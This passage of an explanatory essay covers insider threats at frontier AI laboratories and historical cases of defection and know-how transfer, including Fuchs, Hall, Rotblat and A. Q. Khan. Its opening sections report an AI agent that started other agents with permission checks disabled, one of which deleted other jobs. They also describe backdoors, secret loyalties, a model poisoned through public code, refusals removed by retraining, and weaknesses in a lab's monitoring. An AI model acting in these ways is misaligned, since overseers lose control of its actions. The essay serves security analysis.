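# Defection, insider threat and side-switching at frontier AI laboratories

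## What people inside an AI laboratory can take or change

A frontier AI laboratory trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or secrets. At a frontier laboratory, insiders include researchers who design training runs, technicians who maintain the computers and contractors who grade a model's answers from home. Most insiders presumably harm nobody, but the worry is how much a single one who meant harm could take or change.

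*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the threat as an insider using authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice is not required. It lists espionage, sabotage, corruption and unauthorised disclosure among the threat's forms. CISA revised its guide for employers in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) gives accidental exposure of sensitive data as an example alongside theft and sabotage.

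### Spies, leakers, saboteurs and people who change jobs

Spying means obtaining secrets for a foreign state or, more loosely, for a rival company. Theft for gain is stealing for private benefit, such as money, a better job or a business of one's own. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to the public, the press or another outsider. Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, who may well be inside the company. Anthropic, for example, has a policy for employees who believe it has broken its own safety rules. In early 2026 it widened the reporting channels and added a way to ask questions informally before making a report.

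Sabotage is harder to define. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US professional association, defines it as destroying property to harm one's own organisation or someone in it. This definition is too narrow for AI, because a person can also damage a model by changing it slightly and leaving it running.

Defection means going over to an opposing state or organisation, openly or secretly, with what one knows or holds. Side-switching is a broader term for any move of allegiance or employment to a rival, and most of it is lawful. An engineer who leaves one laboratory for a competitor has switched sides. She may have broken no law and copied no file, but she still brings years of experience of what works.

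These labels overlap because some depend on who received the material, and others on why the person acted or whether the act did damage. If an employee gives a journalist internal documents about a model's dangerous behaviour, the employer will call it a leak, the employee's lawyer will call it whistleblowing, and a prosecutor might call it theft of trade secrets. If the journalist turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service, it was also espionage, whatever the employee believed.

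Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took AI trade secrets from the company, and two publications describe the theft differently. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, says his alleged purpose was to start his own AI company in China. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes a conviction for theft that benefited China. Both descriptions can be true, and INSA's scheme puts intellectual property theft and traditional espionage in a single category.

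*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, applies the phrase "without authorization" to the transfer of the secret, not to the person's credentials. A researcher who is allowed to read a document may still have no right to pass it on.

### Four things at stake

**Model weights** are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. They are the laboratory secret most like an ordinary computer file. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a RAND security researcher explained why thieves want them by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand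 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are old now, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the cost of training.

The thief also avoids the laboratory's safeguards. A laboratory that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once the model runs on somebody else's machines. Nevo added that further training can remove the refusals built into the model.

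Anyone with read access to the weights can copy them, and nothing goes missing because the original stays in place. The copying is most likely to be noticed because the files are so large. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report puts weights at multiple terabytes and describes limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold them. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to move at one gigabit per second, but about 23 days if the limit were one megabyte per second. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. That is plausible for code and documents but much less so for weights behind a working limit, although a network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Once a copy is outside, there is no reliable way to get it back. A court can order its deletion but cannot easily establish that no other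 copy exists.

**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They include a model's architecture and methods for cleaning training data or running a finished model faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models roughly every eight months.

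An insight may be as large as tens of thousands of lines of code or as small as a remark over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. As an example, they say the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to overhear at a party. Their study drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence (bribery, planted job candidates, skilful questioning) as the top concern. The experts also worried about employees accidentally revealing information in conference talks and casual chat.

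An employee can take an insight by remembering it and pass it on in conversation, which a firewall will not detect. The laboratory may learn of the loss only when a rival's product improves, and even then the rival may have found the same technique independently. The laboratory also cannot make anyone forget the insight. The damage is limited because a recipient needs computers, data and engineers to apply the insight, and because it goes stale, sometimes within weeks. A recipient who lacks those resources could still sell it to someone who has them.

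Applying an insight depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice that documents do not fully convey. An experienced engineer may recognise a failing training run from small signs that nobody has written down. A rival can acquire this knowledge by hiring the engineer, but not by stealing files alone.

**Alignment know-how** is knowledge of how to make a model behave as intended and how to test whether it does. Much of it is a kind of algorithmic insight. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Someone who obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every model they trained afterwards more useful and better aligned, though the method alone would not have given them a usable model.

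The category also includes knowledge of where the tests and monitors fail. Losing that looks less benign than the loss in that example, since a rival with better alignment methods may build safer systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic kept specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public version, partly to keep them out of AI training data. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, had spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. People who know of such weaknesses can pass them on as easily as any other insight, and with as little trace. A laboratory can repair the weaknesses it knows about, though, whereas it has no way to take back a training method. Anthropic has patched some of them.

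**The authority to train, alter or release a model** is a permission, so it can't be copied like a file, though someone can steal or borrow the login that grants it. An insider can abuse this authority without taking anything out of the building.

Whether anyone notices a change depends on how crude it is and on what the company records. The same commentary describes an accident on an Anthropic computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.

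A deliberate change could be much harder to notice. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that tampering gets too little attention compared with theft. It covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves someone other than its apparent owner. In 2025 a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" created a backdoor in the R1 model from outside DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it, by planting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training. An insider with access to the training data could add such text directly, without relying on the company to collect it.

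If the laboratory finds the change, it can withdraw the person's access and restore an earlier version, provided it knows which one is unaltered. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, the laboratory is in the same position as after a theft, except that many more copies are in circulation.

### Who has access

Staff other than researchers also hold insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that engineers and information technology staff often need to know a technique to put it to use, that executives see it in presentations, and that every additional employee or contractor raises the risk. The security staff who run the access controls and read the logs are insiders too. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

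Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if the person has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. An ordinary engineer with the right to file a request would qualify, regardless of skill. In May 2025 the company changed its safety policy to exclude all such insiders from the threats that its security standard for more capable models must withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The broader exclusion still applied in August 2026, when Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop such insiders.

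Access extends well beyond employees to a large number of contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Because they never obtained its weights, Anthropic could end their access, and it did so within 90 minutes of finding out.

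Single-person leverage, meaning the harm or change that one insider can bring about without anyone else's agreement, is therefore a better measure of danger than job title. An engineer who can copy a model's weights using only her own login has complete leverage over those weights. She would have much less under the system that Anthropic described in 2025, which requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval for access that soon expires. That system would not stop her from talking about what she knows, however. Junior staff can also have high leverage. The TrojAI report mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, although few details are public.

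### The cases and their bias

These cases run from wartime Los Alamos to the prosecutions of 2026. Each involves one person or a small group with important access, and at least part of what happened can be reconstructed from court records, official inquiries, company statements or participants' own accounts. The section covers lawful departures as well as crimes because people can take know-how with them in both. It includes nuclear and intelligence cases because AI has a short history and few documented cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there may be no such case to include.

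That finding is compatible with nobody having stolen any weights, and also with thefts that no one detected or no company admitted. The whole record has this problem because known cases are mostly failures that somebody discovered. It omits careful spies who were never caught and employees who thought about selling a secret but gave up because the controls looked too strong.

Percentages drawn from such cases need the same caution. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a US Defense Department training sheet, reports that among known American spies 80% had shown behaviour of security concern, 70% had volunteered and 25% had been through a life crisis. These figures describe only spies who were caught. If odd behaviour helps investigators find spies, 80% is too high for spies in general. The chance that an employee who behaves oddly is a spy must be far lower still, since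 many innocent people behave oddly when their lives are difficult.

The estimated risk of a leak depends heavily on the missing rate. In the 2024 interview, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation is correct if each person's choice is independent of the others', but the 98% is an illustration and has no time period attached. If the figure were 99.9%, the chance of a leak would fall to about 5%. Choosing between these figures would require knowing how many people had comparable access, for how long, and how many of them turned without anyone finding out.

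## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall: atomic spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, but a much smaller group designed the bomb at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico. Several people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist hired at 18. Security officers under General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, listened to telephone calls and read mail, but Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies at the laboratory.

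### Why MI5 cleared Fuchs

Fuchs had been an open communist in Germany. He joined the party in 1932, spoke at public meetings and went into hiding after the Nazis took power. He reached England in September 1933, earned a doctorate at Bristol and then worked in Edinburgh under the physicist Max Born. In 1940 the British interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada, where he joined a communist discussion group in the camp.

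In May 1941, after Fuchs's release, the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him to join the British bomb project at Birmingham. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had information from Germany that Fuchs had been a Communist Party member. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), drawing on newly opened MI5 files, reported that the service repeatedly failed to investigate him properly. Officers may have found the German information easy to discount because the Nazi government had good reason to discredit refugees. During the wartime checks on aliens, Born had also given Fuchs a reference describing him as an anti-Nazi who had belonged to the Social Democrats from 1930 to 1932. The reference was accurate but didn't mention that he then joined the Communist Party.

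Carelessness only partly explains why Fuchs was cleared. Drawing on MI5 records, Kassimeris and Price write in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023) that he got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, with Peierls vouching for him. Many other scientists with communist sympathies were also cleared because winning the war came first. In peacetime they would have been refused. Peierls also rejected a compromise in which Fuchs would do calculations without knowing their purpose. He recalled telling officials that Fuchs would be useless to him on those terms and that there was "no half-way house" (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*).

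### What Fuchs passed, and to whom

Fuchs approached the Soviets himself. The National Archives in London dates this to 1942 in its description of one of his MI5 files, while a Soviet file quoted by Spartacus Educational gives August 1941. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon* raises the possibility that he started even earlier, when Moscow was still aligned with Nazi Germany. If he did, that would badly damage his lawyer's argument in court that he had wanted to help the Soviets beat the Nazis.

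In Britain, Fuchs gave his material to Ursula Kuczynski, a German communist who worked for Soviet military intelligence. In America, he gave it to Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist. Wellerstein explains that such couriers were needed because the authorities were watching both weapons scientists and Soviet diplomats, and a meeting between the two would have stood out. Gold was plump and forgettable, and nobody had reason to follow him.

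At the end of 1943 Fuchs moved to New York with Peierls to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating out the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. In August 1944 he joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with conventional explosives. In 1945 he gave Gold an account of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch with its important dimensions. He also told the Soviets that a test was coming in July.

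After the war Fuchs returned to Britain and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's atomic research establishment, where he continued spying until early 1949. Some of the information he passed was useful for diplomacy rather than for building weapons. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, says that Fuchs enabled Moscow to learn how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. Stalin's negotiators could take a hard line over Berlin because they knew the stockpile was too small to threaten the whole Soviet Union.

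Fuchs spied for ideological reasons. He wrote in his confession that he used Marxist philosophy to keep two compartments in his mind, one for friendship and one for spying, and he called the result "a controlled schizophrenia". His friends at Los Alamos had no idea he was a spy. He babysat for colleagues and lent his car to the physicist Richard Feynman, whose wife was dying in a hospital in Albuquerque.

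### Hall volunteers at 19

The project recruited Hall, a Harvard prodigy, in January 1944. His sympathy for the Soviet Union was obvious, but he passed the security check without trouble, according to a Kirkus Reviews notice of *Bombshell*, the 1997 book on Hall by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel. At Los Alamos he first helped measure how much uranium a bomb would need. He then moved to implosion experiments and came to lead a team while still a teenager.

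In October 1944 Hall took leave to spend his 19th birthday in New York and looked for a Soviet contact there. An employee at Amtorg, the Soviet trading company, gave him the name of Sergey Kurnakov, a military journalist who also worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall handed Kurnakov a report on the laboratory, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb. Saville Sax, his friend and former Harvard roommate, took the same report to the Soviet consulate. Over the following months Hall supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, first through Sax and then through Lona Cohen, a more experienced courier.

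Hall said in the 1990s that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on atomic weapons because he feared that a fascist government in Washington might one day control them. Wellerstein is suspicious of this account because nearly everything known about Hall's reasons comes from Hall himself, half a century later, and the balance of power was an easier argument to make in 1997 than in 1944. He suspects that a very clever 19-year-old's confidence in his own judgement had a lot to do with the decision to spy. Hall seems to have partly agreed, since he came to see his younger self as arrogant.

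### Why compartmentalisation failed to contain them

Groves believed in compartmentalisation, giving each person only the secrets their own work required. He applied it across the project, so most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought the work would go faster if the laboratory's scientists could discuss each other's problems, so he persuaded Groves to relax the rule for them. They held these discussions at a weekly colloquium.

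Need-to-know rules can only keep secrets from people who don't need them for their work, so stricter rules at Los Alamos would have made less difference to Fuchs than one might expect. He was assigned to work on the theory of implosion, which required knowing how the bomb worked. Hall needed this knowledge too, though to a lesser degree, because his experiments tested the implosion system.

Openness mattered more for subjects outside a scientist's own work. In autumn 1945 Enrico Fermi lectured at Los Alamos on the physics of a possible hydrogen bomb, and Fuchs later passed the contents of the lectures to the Soviets. Fuchs had also carried knowledge from one compartment to another when he moved to Los Alamos, because he had already learned about uranium separation in New York. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report held by Papers Past, Gordon Dean, the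 chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and said that Fuchs "knew all about it".

Compartmentalization between sites worked better. Fuchs had never worked at the plutonium plants. He told his interrogators that he had given the Soviets nothing that would speed up plutonium production, although he had passed on what he picked up about it in his last months at Los Alamos.

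Soviet intelligence compartmentalised its own agents more successfully. Hall did not know that Fuchs was passing similar information (Gusterson, 2023). Its officers could therefore check each man's account against the other's, and neither man could betray the other.

### Venona and the two outcomes

In late 1946, Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, reported concerns about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because, as Kassimeris and Price explain, Fuchs had stopped meeting his handlers. He resumed the meetings later that year.

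The evidence that eventually identified him came from old telegrams. During the war, Soviet officials in the United States had cabled coded reports to Moscow, and the US government kept copies. A clerk would turn a message into numbers and then add random numbers from a "one-time pad" that only the sender and receiver had copies of. This code is unbreakable if each page of the pad is used for only one message, but the Soviets had issued some pages twice. If messages *A* and *B* were both hidden with the same random numbers *K*, subtracting one intercepted text from the other gives (*A* + *K*) − (*B* + *K*) = *A* − *B*, which removes the random numbers. Codebreakers can then slowly work out both messages by guessing likely phrases.

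The American programme that decrypted Soviet cables was later named Venona. The US Energy Department's history *The VENONA Intercepts* says that army codebreakers started in 1943, read their first fragments in 1946 and were recovering many messages by 1948. They could not break any messages sent after 1945. The cables used codenames, which investigators had to match to real people. In 1949 the decrypts pointed to a member of the British team in America, codenamed REST and later CHARLES, who had passed documents in 1944. MI5 quickly settled on Fuchs and Peierls as the main suspects and tapped both men's telephones.

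Neither government wanted to reveal Venona in court, so MI5 needed Fuchs to confess. He denied everything to its interrogator, William Skardon, in December 1949. In early January Harwell told him he would have to resign because his father had taken a professorship in East Germany. He confessed on 24 January. His biographer Nancy Thorndike Greenspan believes Skardon had told him he might keep his job if he admitted to his earlier spying. Fuchs's written statement does mention such a choice, but his lawyer did not raise it at the trial. Fuchs pleaded guilty on 1 March 1950, and the hearing lasted less than ninety minutes. The judge sentenced him to fourteen years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that had been an ally at the time, and he served nine. He was convicted seven to nine years after his first contact with the Soviets, depending on which starting date is right.

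Codebreakers identified Hall in January 1950, a little over five years after his trip to New York, from a cable that misspelt his name and Sax's. The army had already revoked his clearance in June 1946, more than a year after he passed on the design of the bomb. Nobody suspected him of spying at the time. The army acted partly because he subscribed to left-wing publications and partly because his sister-in-law had jokingly asked him in a letter to send her one of his big bangs for Guy Fawkes Day.

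FBI agents questioned Hall in March 1951, but he did not confess. That left them with the cable, which they could not show in court without revealing Venona, and which a senior FBI official thought a judge would reject as hearsay anyway. Gold had told the FBI everything after his arrest, which helped convict Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, but he could not help the case against Hall because he had never been Hall's courier. There may have been another reason not to prosecute. NationofChange's *One brother gave the Soviets the A-Bomb* (2022) reports that the FBI discovered Hall's older brother, Edward, was designing rocket engines for nuclear missiles at a secret Air Force facility. Dave Lindorff, the journalist who obtained the FBI file, infers that the Air Force obstructed the case to keep its missile expert. The lack of usable evidence is enough to explain the decision, though. Hall moved to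 Cambridge in 1962, worked there as a biophysicist, and was not publicly known as a spy until the US government released the Venona cables in 1995.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway calls it a copy of the American plutonium bomb, though probably not an exact one, because an exact copy would have cost more. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, had told him that they copied it because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly, and Khariton and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had information about a design that worked.

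For most of the war, however, the Soviet leadership had made poor use of what its spies sent. In October 1941 Moscow received a British report from a different agent showing that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city at the time, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to make the country waste money. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

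Kurchatov was more impressed, writing that the intelligence let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But he could not tell most of them where it came from, so he made suggestions in seminars and let his staff repeat the research. Some assumed that a second secret team was working on the same problems and credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between six months and three years. Dean said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. After his arrest, Fuchs told a British official "several years" at one point and "one year at least" at another. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and Gusterson gives about two years for Fuchs and Hall together. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that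 Soviet scientists could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that all the spies combined saved roughly two or three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because the Soviets repeated so much of the work.

The case for a low estimate of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union rests on uranium. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. It found large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Soviet scientists had found hidden in a German town, saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. That is about as much time as Fuchs saved them, by many estimates. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The first reactor for making plutonium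 had to shut down for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and these problems, rather than any gap in the design, help explain why it took until 1949.

A bomb needs both a design and the material to go in it, so it can't be ready until both are. If plutonium arrived in 1949, a stolen design saved only the extra time Soviet designers would have needed after that date. Fuchs argued much the same, saying that his information had let them start early and have the design ready when the plutonium arrived. How late they would have been without him is guesswork. They had no plutonium samples to study during the war, and Holloway says Fuchs told them about a property of the metal that had forced the Americans to abandon a simpler type of bomb in 1944. The simpler type does work with enriched uranium, but the Soviets had none until 1951, even though Fuchs had told them about the diffusion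 process years earlier. That date fits the estimate of 1951 or 1952 for a bomb without spies.

The design secrets therefore seem to have saved the Soviets one or two years. History Today calls such a gain insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. Groves would have disagreed, because according to Wellerstein, the better-informed generals never expected secrecy to keep the bomb from the Soviets forever. They wanted to make the Soviet bomb slower and more expensive to build, and two years was a good part of the delay they had hoped for. A stolen AI technique would similarly be of limited use to a thief who lacked the computers to run it, although buying computers may take much less time than opening a uranium mine.

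Fuchs's hydrogen bomb material allows a rough comparison of Soviet work with and without stolen information. In 1948 the Soviets set up two groups to study such a weapon, and only the one under Yakov Zeldovich received what Fuchs had passed on about an American concept. That concept turned out not to work. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in 1953, used an idea from Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group. This was not a controlled experiment, but it shows that a spy can accurately report a design that does not work.

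### Joseph Rotblat and other innocent suspects

The security services that missed Fuchs and Hall devoted much effort to innocent people. MI5 intercepted Peierls's mail in 1947, tapped his telephone in 1949 and, according to Kassimeris and Price, kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for several years after his arrest. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over communist connections while Fuchs was running a division there. After Fuchs's conviction, Britain introduced much more intrusive vetting for atomic work, and the United States later built its own screening system.

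Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, came under suspicion at Los Alamos for wanting to leave. He had joined because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, written about forty years later, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked because Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousands holding down the German army. He asked to go home late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

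Hall contacted the Soviets that same autumn, with what he later said was a similar worry about American power. Rotblat passed nothing to anyone, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier alleging that he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The dossier contained one true fact, that Rotblat had been visiting a friend in Santa Fe. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat wrote that he and the friend discussed literature, the war and his hopes of returning to Poland, but never the project. He suspected that someone had overheard them and passed on a distorted version.

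Rotblat cleared himself because the agents had invented conversations on specific dates, and he could disprove them. The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, after a box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on a train between Washington and New York.

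He learned from earlier and later conversations why others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He had been ordered to keep quiet, so he could not discuss it with any of them before he left.

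## Know-how that moved with people: A. Q. Khan, Soviet weapons scientists and Liang Mong-song

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took home what he had learned in the Netherlands and ran the plant that used it, whereas Klaus Fuchs had passed his secrets to couriers and stayed in his job. Khan brought stolen designs, business contacts and several years of experience, so his case gives some idea of how useful each was.

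### Khan's job at a Urenco subcontractor

Urenco is a consortium that British, Dutch and West German partners formed in 1971 to enrich uranium for power stations. It uses gas centrifuges, in which uranium gas spins inside a fast-rotating tube called a rotor. The spinning separates the rare isotope uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and reactor fuel contains 3 or 4%. Bomb makers typically want at least 80 to 90%, which centrifuges can also produce.

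In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering consultancy that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner, UCN. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a history of nuclear smuggling, a joint committee of Urenco's three governments had to approve any outsider who would see sensitive centrifuge information. FDO avoided the committee by telling officials that Khan would do only metallurgical research and see only material with a low classification. His supporters added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle there, but nobody later checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, looked into him and found nothing suspicious. In 1979 Dutch officials concluded that the economics ministry would have been "highly unlikely" to approve him if anyone had asked it.

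Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information and excluded British and German secrets. His colleagues soon ignored this limit. He was friendly, knew a lot about materials and brought people small presents from Pakistan. He also read German, so in 1974 FDO assigned him to help translate a backlog of German documents. This took him to a restricted building at UCN's Almelo plant known as the "brain box", where he could read scores of classified designs and manufacturing documents. He offered his wife's help with the translation, and FDO accepted although she had no clearance.

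Unlike Fuchs, Khan did not need most of what he saw to do his job, and enforcing the limits of his clearance would have kept the German designs from him.

Khan left with detailed designs for two Dutch centrifuges and a German one, plus some information about more advanced models. He also knew who made the parts, because Urenco bought from specialist firms across Europe and he had visited several of them for FDO. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reckons that he took a list of 100 suppliers. The list was perhaps more important than the designs, because Pakistan's industry could not make the special metals or machine parts precisely enough. Khan later wrote that developing these abilities at home would have ended the project in its early stages, so he bought the plant piece by piece from companies that were glad of the business.

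It is unclear when Khan started spying. By his own account, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974 to offer his help, prompted by India's nuclear test that May. Bhutto wrote in the margin that Khan seemed to be talking sense, and the two met in Karachi in December. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier. Albright mentions some evidence for this. A UCN employee visiting German and Swiss suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had already been asking them questions, and assumed that FDO was working on a centrifuge of its own. During 1975 Khan reportedly sent a steady stream of designs and supplier lists to an official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels.

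### Frits Veerman's warning

Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO who shared an office with Khan and sometimes went to his house for dinner. *The death of Frits Veerman* (de Klerk, 2021) reports that Veerman saw highly classified drawings at Khan's house in mid-1975. Khan asked him to photograph them before they went back to the plant, and Veerman refused.

Accounts of what Veerman did next differ. De Klerk writes that he informed his superiors, who told him to keep his mouth shut. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by officials who went through the surviving records, describes a slower sequence. In 1975 Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The officials could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his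 manager during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well. In September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, he made a detailed report to the parent company's directors, with a BVD officer in the room. But Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO.

Khan kept writing to Veerman from Pakistan. In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of state secrets. Veerman told the BVD that a director had asked for the letter and suggested burning it, since it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it. Veerman kept the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978.

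The National Ombudsman ruled in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected to what Veerman had told the BVD. In 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it likely that he lost his job because of his warnings. These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the ombudsman was judging the security service and the authority was judging the employer. Interior ministry officials found no evidence that the government had colluded in the dismissal, but they were assessing their own government's liability and many records were missing. The court's criminal file on Khan has also disappeared.

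Listening to Veerman might not have been enough to stop Khan, because the government had other warnings in time and did little with them. In August 1975 the embassy official telephoned Emerson, an electrical equipment maker, and asked about a type of frequency converter designed specifically for Urenco. He claimed to work for a Belgian nuclear firm that had no use for one, and Emerson became suspicious. That autumn the embassy sent a French company an order that the company's staff could see came from a particular UCN report. UCN officials then overheard Khan questioning their suppliers at a trade fair in Basel.

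An official told Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, that he seemed to have found a spy. Lubbers worried that Khan might help Urenco's American and Japanese competitors, and later admitted that he had not been thinking about nuclear proliferation. He ordered the BVD to follow Khan, and FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. Khan probably guessed why. He became more careful, and the BVD found no clear evidence. On 15 December 1975 he flew to Pakistan with his family "on holiday". Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have been enough to stop Khan, but thinks that better intelligence work by the BVD might have been.

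The government's silence afterwards may have done more damage than its slowness. It did not investigate what Khan could have taken or tell Britain and Germany, although its treaty with them required it to, so he could keep buying from European firms for years. Senior American officials learned of his project only in 1978. FDO, despite its suspicions, sent him a testimonial regretting his departure.

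A Dutch working group reported in 1980 that it could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in absentia to four years in prison. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that an appeal court quashed the verdict over procedural errors and that the Dutch government dropped the matter. De Klerk explains that the Dutch had given the summons to Pakistan's foreign ministry to deliver and that it never reached Khan.

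### From drawings to enriched uranium

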